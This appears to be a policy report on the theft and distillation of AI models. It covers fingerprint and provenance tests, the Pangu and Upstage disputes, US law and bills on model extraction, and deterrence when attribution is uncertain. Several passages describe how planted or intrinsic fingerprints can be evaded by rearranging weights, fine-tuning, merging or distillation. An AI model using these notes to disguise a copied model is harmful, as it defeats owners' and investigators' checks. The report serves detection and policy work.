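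Recipients who know about the tests can rearrange a model's weights without changing its behaviour. Zhu and colleagues designed their second test to withstand this, but Bin Adil and Aamir note that researchers have defeated fingerprints once thought robust. Using several unrelated tests makes evasion harder. A negative result is weak evidence of innocence if the suspect had the skill and computing power to disguise the model.

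### Testing a model through its answers

If investigators can only send questions to a suspect model, the simplest evidence is a fingerprint that the victim company planted in its own model before the theft. The company trains its model to answer a secret prompt with a secret response, such as a string of ten random digits. An unrelated model has a one in ten billion chance of guessing the string. The company should deposit a dated hash of the prompt and response with a neutral party. Otherwise, the suspect model's developer can claim that the company searched for a coincidental match afterwards.

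The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) lists further fine-tuning among the most common threats to planted fingerprints. In the trials reported by *EverTracer* (2025), some types of fingerprint failed completely after fine-tuning. *FPEdit* (2025) found that planted fingerprints generally weaken as someone merges in more of a clean model (one without the fingerprint), although one type survived at every proportion tested. A student model trained on the stolen model's outputs would probably learn a fingerprint's secret response only if its makers happened to send the stolen model the secret prompt.

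Other tests look for patterns that nobody planted. A teacher suspects copying when two pupils make the same odd mistake, and *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) applies this idea to multiple-choice questions. The test uses 40 questions that the original model consistently gets wrong in a way that an unrelated model seldom does. The tester asks the suspect model each question with the options in four different orders and counts the answers that match the original's. In one example, a relative of the original matched it on 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated model matched it on 10, about what random guessing would produce.

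Zhang and colleagues tested 770 pairs of models and correctly identified 87.8% of the related pairs, while wrongly flagging 1% of the unrelated ones. Four older methods identified between 7% and 19% of related pairs at the same false positive rate. The related models included fine-tuned, merged, compressed and distilled versions. They assumed that nobody had altered the suspect model's answers to evade the test, but a state laboratory might well do so.

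A company that has kept its training records can use a different method. Models remember recent training text slightly better than earlier text, and developers normally shuffle that text at random. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the suspect model predicts the original model's later training examples better than its earlier ones. An independently trained model's predictions should not reflect that random order. Across more than 40 fine-tuned models, the test gave p-values of about 10^-8 or less in all but six cases. Three of the models that largely escaped detection had become much worse at predicting text, so the changes needed to evade the test can make a model much worse.

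This method also helps show who copied whom. If the suspect's makers finished their model before the victim began training, their model can't reflect the order of the victim's training data. A developer should therefore preserve the record of that order as carefully as its weights, and keep it where a thief who reaches the weights won't find it.

Some results from outside tests are harder to interpret. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares how often models choose each possible one-token reply. It found that a flagship model marketed as the vendor's own was statistically indistinguishable from one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, though it says there may be an innocent explanation. It also found that a documented descendant of Llama looked more like Qwen than like any Llama model, apparently because of heavy later training. An investigator relying on that result could have accused customers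 of the wrong company.

### Why a match can be misleading

If the victim screens 1,000 unrelated models with a test that has a 1% false-positive rate, it should expect about ten false matches. If it also screens one real copy, which the test has an 87.8% chance of catching, a match is about eleven times as likely to be false as real.

The same test is much more convincing if investigators already have a good reason to suspect a particular model, such as a payment from its makers to a broker. The table uses Zhang and colleagues' rates.

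| Models tested | Expected true matches | Expected false matches | Share of matches that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 unrelated models and one copy | 0.878 | 10 | 8% |
| Nine unrelated models and one copy | 0.878 | 0.09 | 91% |
| One suspect, with even odds that it is a copy | 0.439 | 0.005 | 99% |

Hugging Face hosted about 2.9 million models in July 2026. Even if a test wrongly flagged only one in 10,000, screening them all would produce around 290 false matches. Bin Adil and Aamir found no false positives in 107 difficult comparisons, but that result is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%.

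Published accuracy figures can mislead for the same reason. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) reported precision of 90–95%, so at least nine in ten of the matches its method found were correct. That share depends on how many related models are in the sample, so it would fall sharply in a search for one stolen model among thousands. When Zhang and colleagues ran the method on their own collection of models and allowed 1% false positives, it detected only 19% of the related pairs.

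Victims can screen many models with a cheap test, then apply a different test to the few it flags. If each test falsely matched 1% of models and their errors were independent, both would falsely match one model in 10,000. But the errors will overlap, because similar designs and training data can cause false matches in both tests.

### The Pangu dispute

In July 2025 a group called HonestAGI accused the Chinese company Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Alibaba had already published Qwen's weights, so HonestAGI was alleging plagiarism rather than theft, but a theft victim might offer similar evidence.

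The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), looked at four sets of weights in each layer's attention mechanism, which relates the words in a text to one another. It calculated each set's standard deviation, which measures how widely the numbers vary, and plotted it layer by layer. The correlations between the two models' curves were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models in the study scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

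Yoon and colleagues concluded that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen, meaning it had reused the conventional model's weights to build one with many specialised parts. They showed that the curves stayed similar when Alibaba openly did this with an earlier model. According to *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model After Allegations of Copying Alibaba's* (zhangxinyuezhangxinyue, 2025), the accusers also pointed to a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's published code.

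Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, denied the accusation on 5 July. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes its statement that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". Huawei said it had trained Pangu from scratch on its own Ascend chips. It acknowledged using open-source code but, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*, insisted it had properly licensed and marked all of it. The copyright notice is consistent with that account, since a developer can reuse another company's code without reusing its model weights.

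Critics on Chinese developer forums objected that standard deviations are too crude to show copying. A standard deviation ignores the order of the numbers, so the lists 1, 5, 9 and 9, 1, 5 have the same one. The study also made a narrow range of comparisons. Some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9, not far below Pangu's score, and the study gave no tested threshold for declaring a match. But Huawei said its model was unrelated to Qwen, so a score at the top of the family's range needed explaining.

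HonestAGI's original page disappeared from GitHub, and a user reposted it as *LLM-Fingerprint* (sweetsky123) with further comparisons. These also showed similarities, but most used the same standard deviation measure, so they added less evidence than independent tests would have. The repost mentions messages from people who claimed to work on Pangu and said the accusation was true, but HonestAGI couldn't verify who they were.

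Bin Adil and Aamir complain that people argued for days over a score of 0.927 before anyone compared it with the scores of unrelated models, and that no neutral party could rerun the analysis. The evidence justified an independent examination but did not settle the matter.

A South Korean dispute shows that a high similarity score can mislead. On 1 January 2026, the head of a rival start-up claimed that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B model from one by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that he found 96.8% similarity in certain LayerNorm parameters, which rescale values inside a model. At a public meeting the next day, Upstage's chief executive called the match a statistical illusion.

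Such parameters usually start at one and stay fairly close to it, so cosine similarity, a common measure, is high for almost any two sets. For example, the lists 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 have a cosine similarity of 99%, although their ups and downs don't match (their correlation is −0.5). The dispute ended within days with technical verification and a public apology, according to *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* (Yoo, 2026).

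A real match may also cover only part of a model. *National AI model project faces controversies over plagiarism claims* describes a model by the Korean company Naver whose vision encoder, the component that processes images, was more than 99.5% similar to one of Alibaba's. This similarity is a reason to ask where the encoder came from, but it reveals little about the language model attached to it.

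### What a match cannot show

If the victim never published its weights, a strong match between them and the suspect model's weights is good evidence that someone copied the files, because rebuilding a leading model's weights from its answers is not practical. A match between outputs is weaker evidence, because the suspect model's developers may have distilled the victim's model, training their own on its answers, without any break-in.

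Neither kind of match identifies the thief or shows whether the laboratory ordered the theft, bought the model or downloaded it after a leak. A match also cannot show whether the laboratory knew the model was stolen, because a software firm might have sold it the model as the firm's own work. A government considering penalties would need messages, contracts or payment records to show that the laboratory knew.

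The suspect model may still contain clues about the theft. If the victim has kept its old checkpoints, it can find the one closest to the suspect model and so estimate the earliest date the theft could have happened. If it planted a different fingerprint in each copy it gave to its cloud providers, it may also be able to tell which copy leaked, though it would still have to find out who took it.

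These methods are of little use if a state laboratory keeps its model secret and lets no outsider query it. Investigators might then have only text that they suspect the model wrote, such as propaganda posts or malicious code. Kuditipudi and colleagues developed two tests for this situation. One checks the text for phrases from the original's training data, but it needs several hundred thousand tokens even if the model is an unaltered copy.

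The other test works with a few hundred tokens, but the victim has to repeat the last part of its training several times with the data in a different order. If the full training run cost $300 million, each repeat of the final 1% would cost about $3 million. In trials on very small models, the test stopped working once the suspect model had been fine-tuned on 1% as much data as the original training used, which a state laboratory could easily do.

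The victim's government would then need a copy of the weights from a defector, a seized machine or its own spies. It could also propose that a neutral laboratory compare fingerprints of the two models. A refusal would prove little, since few states would let outsiders examine a secret military model even if their own engineers had built it.

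## Responding to a state that obtains the model second-hand

A state that buys or downloads a stolen model after the theft did not carry out the break-in. A provenance test may show that the state's laboratory has the model, but it can't show how the model got there. The state will probably offer an innocent explanation, and how believable that is depends on the route the model took.

### How a state can explain having the model

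A laboratory that bought the weights from a gang or broker can admit having the model but deny knowing it was stolen. That denial is hard to believe if the model is a leading private one. If the developer has never licensed copies, nobody could lawfully sell one, and a price of a few million dollars for files that cost hundreds of millions to produce should have made any buyer suspicious. The best evidence may come from the buyer's own checks, if it compared the offered model with the developer's public service. A batch of odd test questions in the developer's logs from the week of the sale would suggest that the buyer knew whose model it was getting.

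The victim's government can tell other governments that the model is stolen, so that anyone who buys it or keeps a copy after that can't easily plead ignorance. But a notice also confirms that the broker's files are genuine, which may raise their price. In the first week, a private notice to the few governments whose laboratories could make good use of the model is probably safer than a public one.

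A state has a better excuse if a domestic company bought the model, renamed it and supplied it under an ordinary contract. Officials can then show a tender, an invoice and a product with the company's name on it. Such a contract would not look unusual in China. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) cites an analysis of nearly 3,000 AI-related Chinese military contracts. The analysis found systematic routes from commercial laboratories into military use.

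The supplier's hardware may show that it could not have trained the model from scratch. Suppose that training took 5 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, and that one AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. A firm with 1,000 chips would need about four years. If it delivered the model six months after winning the contract, the officials who approved its bid should have asked how it could do so that quickly. The firm could answer that it had started from an open-weight model, but investigators with access to the weights could test that claim.

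If the laboratory distils its stolen copy into a new model and deletes the copy, the state can say that its own engineers built the new model, or at worst that they trained it on answers they had paid for. A server that generates 5,000 tokens a second would produce ten billion tokens of training data in 23 days, without sending any requests to the victim company.

If a student model clearly reproduces the stolen model's distinctive behaviour, but neither the company nor its cloud partners have any record of large-scale querying, the laboratory that trained the student may have had a private copy. This inference is fairly weak, because resellers hide who is sending the queries and one student can be trained on another's outputs. It would be much stronger if the student reproduced something the company had never released, such as the behaviour of an unfinished checkpoint.

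After a public leak, a state's possession of the model proves almost nothing about how the state got it, since thousands of other people have it. To contradict a state that says it downloaded the leaked files, investigators need evidence that it got the model another way. This could be test results or a finished derivative from before the leak, or a match with a later checkpoint than the leaked one. A state that already has the model benefits from a leak, because its copy is then no longer evidence of a purchase. If the model appears online just as police close in on a broker, someone may be trying to give the buyer another explanation for having it.

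### The crime of receiving a stolen secret

US law punishes people who receive a stolen trade secret as well as those who steal it. Section 1832 of Title 18 of the US Code, on trade secret theft, covers anyone who receives, buys or possesses a secret knowing it was stolen or obtained without authorisation. Section 1831, on economic espionage, has a matching rule. Under both sections, prosecutors must otherwise prove the same things as for the theft itself, and the maximum sentences are the same.

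Because the law covers possession, a firm that bought the model innocently can commit the offence later if it learns the truth and keeps using the files. A formal notice from the victim is therefore valuable, because knowledge is difficult to prove before one is sent. Suspicion isn't enough, although American courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge. The Supreme Court explained in 2011 that a person is wilfully blind if he believes that a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A software firm that told the broker never to mention where the files came from might meet that test, but one that didn't ask probably would not.

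Another obstacle is that the trade secret statutes apply to foreigners acting abroad only if an act in furtherance of the offence was committed in the United States. A break-in at an American company meets this condition for the thief, but a buyer who became involved a month later could argue that his own offence took place entirely in Country C. Test questions that he sent to the company's American servers might help prosecutors rebut this argument.

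Prosecutors can therefore threaten the broker and the software firm's managers more easily than the laboratory in Country D, because the laboratory's officials are unlikely to travel and could claim immunity for official acts.

### No settled rule against buying

International law has no settled rule that forbids a state from buying stolen secrets. Unless the state adopts the theft as its own conduct, it is responsible only for the purchase, and the victim's government has to identify an obligation that the purchase breached.

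No general treaty requires states to block imports of stolen data or help return it, but a treaty does require this for stolen art. A 1970 UNESCO convention requires its members to prohibit imports of catalogued objects stolen from museums in other member states. Members must also help return these objects on request, with compensation for an innocent buyer.

Trade law comes closer to covering second-hand acquisition. TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, requires members to let the owners of secret information prevent others from acquiring it dishonestly. This includes acquisition by third parties who knew, or were grossly negligent in not knowing, that the information had been obtained dishonestly. If a company in Country D bought the model and the law there gave the developer no way to stop it, the developer's government could complain that Country D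 had broken the agreement. But the complaint would take years, the WTO has had no working appeals body since 2019, and Country D could invoke an exception for essential security interests. The argument is also much weaker if the buyer was a military laboratory rather than a company.

Germany's purchase of bank data is the best-documented example of a government openly buying stolen secrets. Heinrich Kieber had copied customer records while working for LGT, a Liechtenstein bank, and approached Germany's foreign intelligence service in 2006. The service reportedly paid him about €4.2 million. Tax investigators used the records to open cases against hundreds of people, and in February 2008 they searched the home of Klaus Zumwinkel, the head of Deutsche Post.

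Two other suspects, a couple whose home investigators had also searched, complained to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which ruled against them in November 2010. It held that the data could justify a search even if officials had broken the law in acquiring it, and it did not decide whether they had. The ruling concerned the rights of German suspects, so it left open whether Germany had wronged Liechtenstein.

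North Rhine-Westphalia bought a disc of Swiss bank data for €2.5 million through a go-between. A Credit Suisse employee had copied the records, and an Austrian acquaintance negotiated with German tax inspectors. Swiss police arrested both men. The go-between died in custody, and a Swiss court gave the employee a suspended two-year sentence in 2011. In March 2012, Switzerland issued arrest warrants for three of the inspectors on suspicion of aiding economic espionage and breaching bank secrecy. Germany does not extradite its citizens to countries outside the EU, so the warrants mainly kept the three out of Switzerland.

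The warrants did not stop the trade. By 2017 North Rhine-Westphalia had bought eleven sets of data for about €18 million. The state said these purchases, and the confessions they prompted from nervous taxpayers, had brought in around €7 billion across Germany. Switzerland had also tried diplomacy, signing a tax agreement in 2011 that would have committed Germany not to actively seek stolen Swiss bank data, but the upper house of the German parliament blocked it. Swiss intelligence also paid a private investigator to spy on the tax inspectors, and a German court convicted him in 2017.

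Germany's purchases of stolen bank data suggest that a state can buy stolen secrets repeatedly and openly without any international court condemning it. This precedent applies only partly to AI, because Germany was enforcing tax law against its own residents, and by then few governments sympathised with Swiss bank secrecy. A laboratory that buys a stolen model gains a commercial or military advantage at the owner's expense. After Germany's first large payment, more sellers came forward, so a government that pays well for one stolen model should expect offers from other thieves.

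### Copying through "transfer stations"

The closest AI case involves copying through intermediaries. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, an advisory from September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, since at least late 2024.

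The leading American developers bar customers in China, so the Chinese companies allegedly used a grey market of resellers known as transfer stations. A reseller typically holds accounts registered outside China, forwards the customer's request through one of them and sends back the answer. The developer sees the reseller's location and payment details instead of the customer's. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, the companies also spread their requests across several cloud providers and resellers, and used software that switched to another path whenever a developer blocked one.

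In February 2026, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a single account might look like an ordinary busy customer. Just Security reports that one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated requests. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours.

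The agencies describe the copying as "Likely with Chinese government awareness". They allege that the government probably knew about the copying, not that it ordered, paid for or controlled it, or that officials received the results. In American intelligence reports, "likely" conventionally means a probability of 55% to 80%. If the agencies used the word in that sense, they accepted a 20% to 45% chance that Beijing did not know. They did not say in their summary which part of the government knew, or when it found out. Knowledge alone would not satisfy the legal tests for treating the companies' conduct as China's own. It might support an argument that China should have stopped them, if distillation infringed America's rights under international law, which is doubtful.

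The agencies allege that the companies broke the developers' terms of use and evaded geographic limits, not that they stole weights. DeepSeek had denied part of an earlier version of this accusation. Its researchers told reviewers, in exchanges that *Nature* published in September 2025 alongside a paper on DeepSeek's R1 model, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained some AI-written answers. A model can therefore pick up traces of another by accident, which gives a second-hand recipient another way to explain a resemblance.

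The advisory also contains an error that an accused company could exploit. The agencies say that DeepSeek copied a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. The list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released only at the end of September 2025. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the next month. It later updated both, which may account for some of the mismatch, but the dates can't all be right. The error doesn't disprove the accusation, but when a government asks others to trust intelligence it can't publish, a mistake in the part they can check makes the rest harder to trust.

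In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report repeating that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. The committees had received classified briefings but also drew on the September advisory, so their report is only partly independent confirmation.

Transfer stations, like the brokers in a weight theft, hide the customer from the victim. But a developer can close a reseller's accounts and, as the agencies recommend, subtly alter its answers to suspected copiers to make the answers less useful as training data. Resellers also have to keep requesting answers every day, which leaves a long record of payments and requests, whereas a broker may need only one sale.

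### What existing US measures require

American officials have several tools they can use against a recipient of a stolen model. These tools differ mainly in how much officials must show about what the recipient knew.

| Measure | What officials must establish about the recipient |
|---|---|
| Criminal charge of receiving a trade secret | It knew that someone had stolen the secret, proved beyond reasonable doubt |
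| Sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 | It knowingly benefited from a significant theft that seriously threatens US security, foreign policy or the economy |
| Sanctions under a 2015 presidential order on hacking | It knew that hackers had taken the secret, and used it for commercial gain or is itself a commercial entity |
| Entity List, which restricts exports of US goods and technology | There is reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to think that its activities harm US security or foreign policy |

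The first three measures fit stolen weights better than distillation because, according to Just Security, it is an open question whether a model's outputs are trade secrets. The 2015 order suits a software firm that buys a model for resale but is a poor fit for a military laboratory, which isn't a business and may have no commercial purpose. The Entity List has the lowest threshold and doesn't require officials to prove that the recipient knew of the theft.

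Intermediaries make the Entity List easier to evade. A laboratory that can't buy American chips can rent them through a foreign cloud company, and some listed Chinese companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks. US officials can extend restrictions to companies that a listed party mostly owns, but a sponsor can fund and direct a front company without owning it. Investigators therefore need to know who funds and directs the front company, as well as who owns it.

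### NSTM-4 and the two bills

In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, signed NSTM-4, a memorandum that addresses copying through intermediaries. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) quotes its finding that entities mainly based in China were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. In the memorandum, the White House promises to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, develop good defensive practice and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable, but it imposes no penalties. The day after the memorandum's release, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about three of the Chinese companies, and sent a formal message to Beijing.

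Two bills would go further. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) defines a "model extraction attack" as taking a private model's capabilities without authorisation in order to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The definition also requires evading access controls, using fraudulent or unauthorised credentials, or breaking terms that forbid training on the model's outputs. Officials may infer a person's purpose from circumstances such as the volume and pattern of requests, the coordinated use of many accounts, or a match between the requests and another model's development schedule.

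The bill covers transfer stations separately, as "fraudulent account network providers". The term applies to any foreign entity that "knowingly and intentionally" provides accounts that let barred users get around a developer's location restrictions. The reseller needn't know that its customer is training a model. The bill exempts services, such as virtual private networks, that only help people in a restricted country reach the open internet for free expression.

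The U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), known as the BLADE Act, uses similar definitions to the House bill but words its definition of an attack differently. The House bill refers to "such querying", which suggests sending requests to a model, while the Senate bill refers to "such extraction", which could more easily include copying files. Both bills mention weights in their opening statements and in their definitions of a private model, but not in their definitions of an attack.

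The bills also differ on penalties. Under the House version, a committee of officials would vote on whether to put attackers and their account providers on the Entity List, and the president could choose whether to impose sanctions. The Senate version would make both measures compulsory unless the president certifies to Congress that a waiver is in the national interest. Just Security prefers the House version because the government has more to bargain with if it can withdraw the threat of penalties. That seems right for second-hand cases in particular, since an intermediary may be willing to name the buyer to avoid sanctions.

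The table gives the likely result for five foreign parties under the attack and account-provider definitions. None of them helped plan anyone else's actions.

| Party | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| A reseller that knowingly sells accounts to a barred laboratory | Covered | Covered |
| A laboratory that distils a model through those accounts | Covered | Covered |
| A gang that breaks in, copies the weights and sells them | Doubtful, because it sent the model no queries | Arguable, but it wanted to sell the model, not build another |
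| A broker who resells the stolen files | Not covered, because he provides no accounts | Not covered, for the same reason |
| A laboratory that buys the weights later | Probably not covered | Probably not covered, because someone else did the extracting |

The bills therefore cover the intermediaries in a distillation campaign much better than those in a weight theft. A laboratory that ran the stolen model unchanged would have a further defence, because it would not be building another model. Both bills do require officials to identify government agencies that gave attackers material assistance. This could expose a sponsor, but a state that bought the model afterwards may not have assisted the attackers. Congress could close this gap by adding a clause on anyone who knowingly acquires or uses stolen weights.

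Neither bill had become law by mid-November 2026, as far as public reports show. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the House bill in April by 43 votes to none, according to The Lobby's legislative tracker, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). In June the bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, filed an amendment to attach it to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it on 15 November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026). Senators introduced the BLADE Act on 5 August, and U.S. Senate records show that it went to the Banking Committee.

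A third, more modest proposal followed in October. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that the bill would have NIST, the government's standards institute, help to counter foreign distillation. The executive branch had been cautious too. By mid-October it had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), although Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, was already on the list for helping to modernise China's military.

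### Objections to the bills

Critics of the House bill mostly accept its purpose. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, calls the bill a strong starting point but wants changes to avoid discouraging legitimate research. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) focuses on objections to the bill's reliance on terms of service. These are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time, so a developer could widen the scope of federal sanctions by rewriting its own terms.

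The definitions support that worry, because both bills cover any foreign person, in any country, who carries out an extraction attack. A doctoral student in Britain who used his own account to train a small model on an American model's answers could meet the definition if the American model's terms of use forbade it. Officials would be unlikely to pursue him, but if they identified him as an attacker, the Senate bill would require sanctions unless the president issued a waiver. His university might tell him to choose another topic to avoid that risk.

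Inferring someone's purpose from patterns of use could also implicate innocent people. Safety researchers often send thousands of similar questions about one ability, and a large team may use several accounts. The bills cover only people who are building or improving another model, but many research groups do that, so their ordinary tests could look like preparation for copying.

Critics cited by 何 suggest limiting the definition to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. This would protect the student and still cover laboratories that use transfer stations. They also want the government to publish a summary of the evidence against each party on its proposed list of attackers, since it might otherwise rely too heavily on what AI companies tell it. The dating problem in the September advisory is a good argument for such summaries, though even a summary could sometimes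 reveal an informant.

If the law requires proof of knowledge, a reseller can avoid asking what customers do or where they are, and then deny having "knowingly and intentionally" helped anyone evade a restriction. Congress could cover resellers who should have known. That would make evasion harder, but it would also threaten ordinary software companies that include access to an American model in their products and can't check every user. American cloud companies have similar concerns about having to screen customers for links to listed laboratories, and Just Security calls those concerns legitimate.

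Penalties can also affect people several steps beyond the recipient. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that users can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. If a laboratory published a model it had built from stolen weights, American businesses might adopt it in good faith. Full sanctions on the laboratory could disrupt those businesses' products, so the government would need to give them time to switch to another model.

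Chinese companies can also reply that American developers trained their models on vast amounts of text taken from the internet, some of it perhaps unlawfully. Just Security treats this as a serious counterargument. It has some force against strict rules on distillation, but much less against penalties for knowingly buying weights stolen in a break-in.

A rule against knowingly possessing stolen weights would still need exceptions. After a public leak, security firms and university researchers abroad might download the model to find out how dangerous it was and how to detect its use. They would know it was stolen, just as the laboratory in Country D would. Congress could exempt people who register their copies, keep them secure and use them only for safety work, but a state laboratory might then claim the exemption by presenting itself as a safety institute.

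## Choosing a response when a state's role is suspected but unproven

A provenance test and a few payment records may convince the victim's government that Country D's laboratory has the stolen model, but leave it unsure whether Country D ordered the theft. If the government waits for proof, rival models may catch up with the stolen one before anyone faces consequences for the theft, but if it acts on a wrong guess, it punishes a state that did nothing, or much less than it supposed. How sure the government needs to be depends on which response it is considering.

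### What deniability does

Deniability can be useful to a state that steals through a gang or a broker even if the victim knows exactly who was behind the theft. *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) distinguishes deniability from uncertainty, which concerns how confident the victim is about the attacker's identity. An attacker has deniability if it has arranged the attack so that it can still deny taking part. In 2014, for instance, hardly anyone doubted that the soldiers without insignia in Ukraine were Russian, but Russia denied sending them.

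Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, use the term "implausible deniability" for cases where a state's sponsorship is apparent but unacknowledged. They argue that many covert operations were open secrets, and that some worked only because the target knew who was responsible. A senior CIA officer once described American operations against Indonesia as holding its president's feet to the fire, which could work only if the president noticed.

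A state that steals an AI model rarely wants to send a message, so it would rather stay hidden. But once the victim finds out, an implausible denial can give both governments a reason not to escalate. The political scientist Austin Carson developed this idea from cases such as the Korean War, in which Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones in planes with Chinese or North Korean markings. American officials knew but kept quiet, because public anger might have pushed them into a wider war. The secrecy also allowed the Soviet Union to keep the fighting limited without appearing to back down.

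The victim's government could use the same logic after a model theft. It could tell Country D privately what it knows and demand that the laboratory stop using the model. Country D's leaders could then comply without admitting anything. But if the government stays silent in public, other companies get no warning and other states see no penalty for theft. A quiet bargain is also harder to check than it was in Korea, where each side could see whether the other was keeping to the limits, because nobody outside the laboratory can see whether it has deleted its copies.

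Deniability doesn't reliably lead the victim to respond with restraint. In survey experiments by Sukin and Hedgecock, cadets at the US Military Academy were more likely to favour an escalatory response when the attack was deniable, but they preferred less intense responses. These results are consistent because deniable attacks usually involve little violence, so a response can exceed the attack and still be fairly mild. Cadets answering a survey don't face the consequences of their choices, so the experiments are only a rough guide to what a cabinet would do.

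### Whether proxies still protect a sponsor

In *The Illogic of Plausible Deniability* (2022), the political scientist Justin Canfil argued that states may no longer benefit from using proxies in cyberspace. A state that works through outsiders gives up some control in exchange for deniability. If investigators can trace the hackers and governments blame the state anyway, it gets little in return.

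The Yahoo and i-Soon cases support Canfil's argument, since American prosecutors named the officers allegedly behind the hackers. But the record can't include cases in which the sponsor stayed hidden. The same problem affects the dataset behind *Security through obfuscation*, which covers 1,265 cyber incidents that became known between 2000 and 2019. That study supports the opposite view, stressing how prominently proxies feature in efforts to obscure who was responsible.

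Surveys by Scott Williamson, which Sukin and Hedgecock summarise, suggest that using a proxy gives a state some protection. People blamed the sponsoring state less when a proxy carried out the attack, but they wanted forceful retaliation against the proxy just as much as against a sponsor.

Canfil's argument is probably weaker for model theft than for most hacking. A sponsor of model theft needs to avoid blame only until newer models overtake the stolen one, whereas a sponsor of sabotage may need to avoid it for years. If investigators take a year to identify the sponsor of a model theft, it has already avoided blame for long enough.

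### Deterrence when the evidence is uncertain

The threat of punishment deters a state less if the victim may blame someone else. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, built a mathematical model of this problem with several potential attackers and one defender. It works as follows:

1. At most one attacker gets an opportunity, and decides whether to take it. He gains x from attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against him.
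2. The defender sees only a signal, such as the location of the servers or the style of the malicious code. The signal may also suggest that nothing has happened.
3. The defender combines the signal with what it expects of each attacker, and works out the probability β that a given attacker is guilty.
4. It gains y from punishing a guilty attacker and loses 1 − y from punishing an innocent one. It therefore retaliates only if β is greater than 1 − y.

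A defender can see an attack where there was none, miss a real one, or blame the wrong party. In 1998 the US Defense Department found intruders in its networks while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq. Investigators suspected Iraq. The trail led through Abu Dhabi, and the United States sent a strike team there. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

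The model's main result is that one aggressive state makes it harder to blame the others. Suppose the evidence of a theft fits Country D and Country F equally well, and the two usually steal equally often. Each then has a 50% chance of being guilty. If Country F starts stealing three times as often, the chance that Country D committed any such theft falls to 25%. Country D now runs less risk of punishment, so it has more reason to steal, even though the two have never cooperated.

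States already exploit suspicion of other states to hide their own attacks. According to US officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was a believable culprit because of its earlier attacks. In the model, attackers are most likely to lay a false trail to a state that is aggressive and whose own attacks are easy to recognise. For the same reason, a state sponsoring the theft of an AI model might prefer a gang based in a rival's territory.

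In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky criticise a strategy that concentrates on China and Russia, because other states would feel freer to attack, and their attacks would make China and Russia look less suspicious. In the 2020 paper, they recommend focusing extra threats on the attackers who are easiest to deter, either because their attacks are easy to attribute or because they would respond most to a slightly greater risk of punishment. For model theft, these might include states whose laboratories depend on imported AI chips.

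### Why weak evidence and perfect evidence both cause trouble

Punishing suspects more readily may not fully make up for poor evidence, because a state is deterred by how much an attack raises its risk of punishment. If Country D expects a 60% chance of punishment when it steals and a 50% chance when it doesn't, stealing adds only ten percentage points to that risk. In the model, a defender who is more willing to retaliate does still deter more attacks overall. Richard Clarke and Robert Knake proposed something close to readier punishment in 2010, when they argued for holding governments responsible for every cyberattack from their territory.

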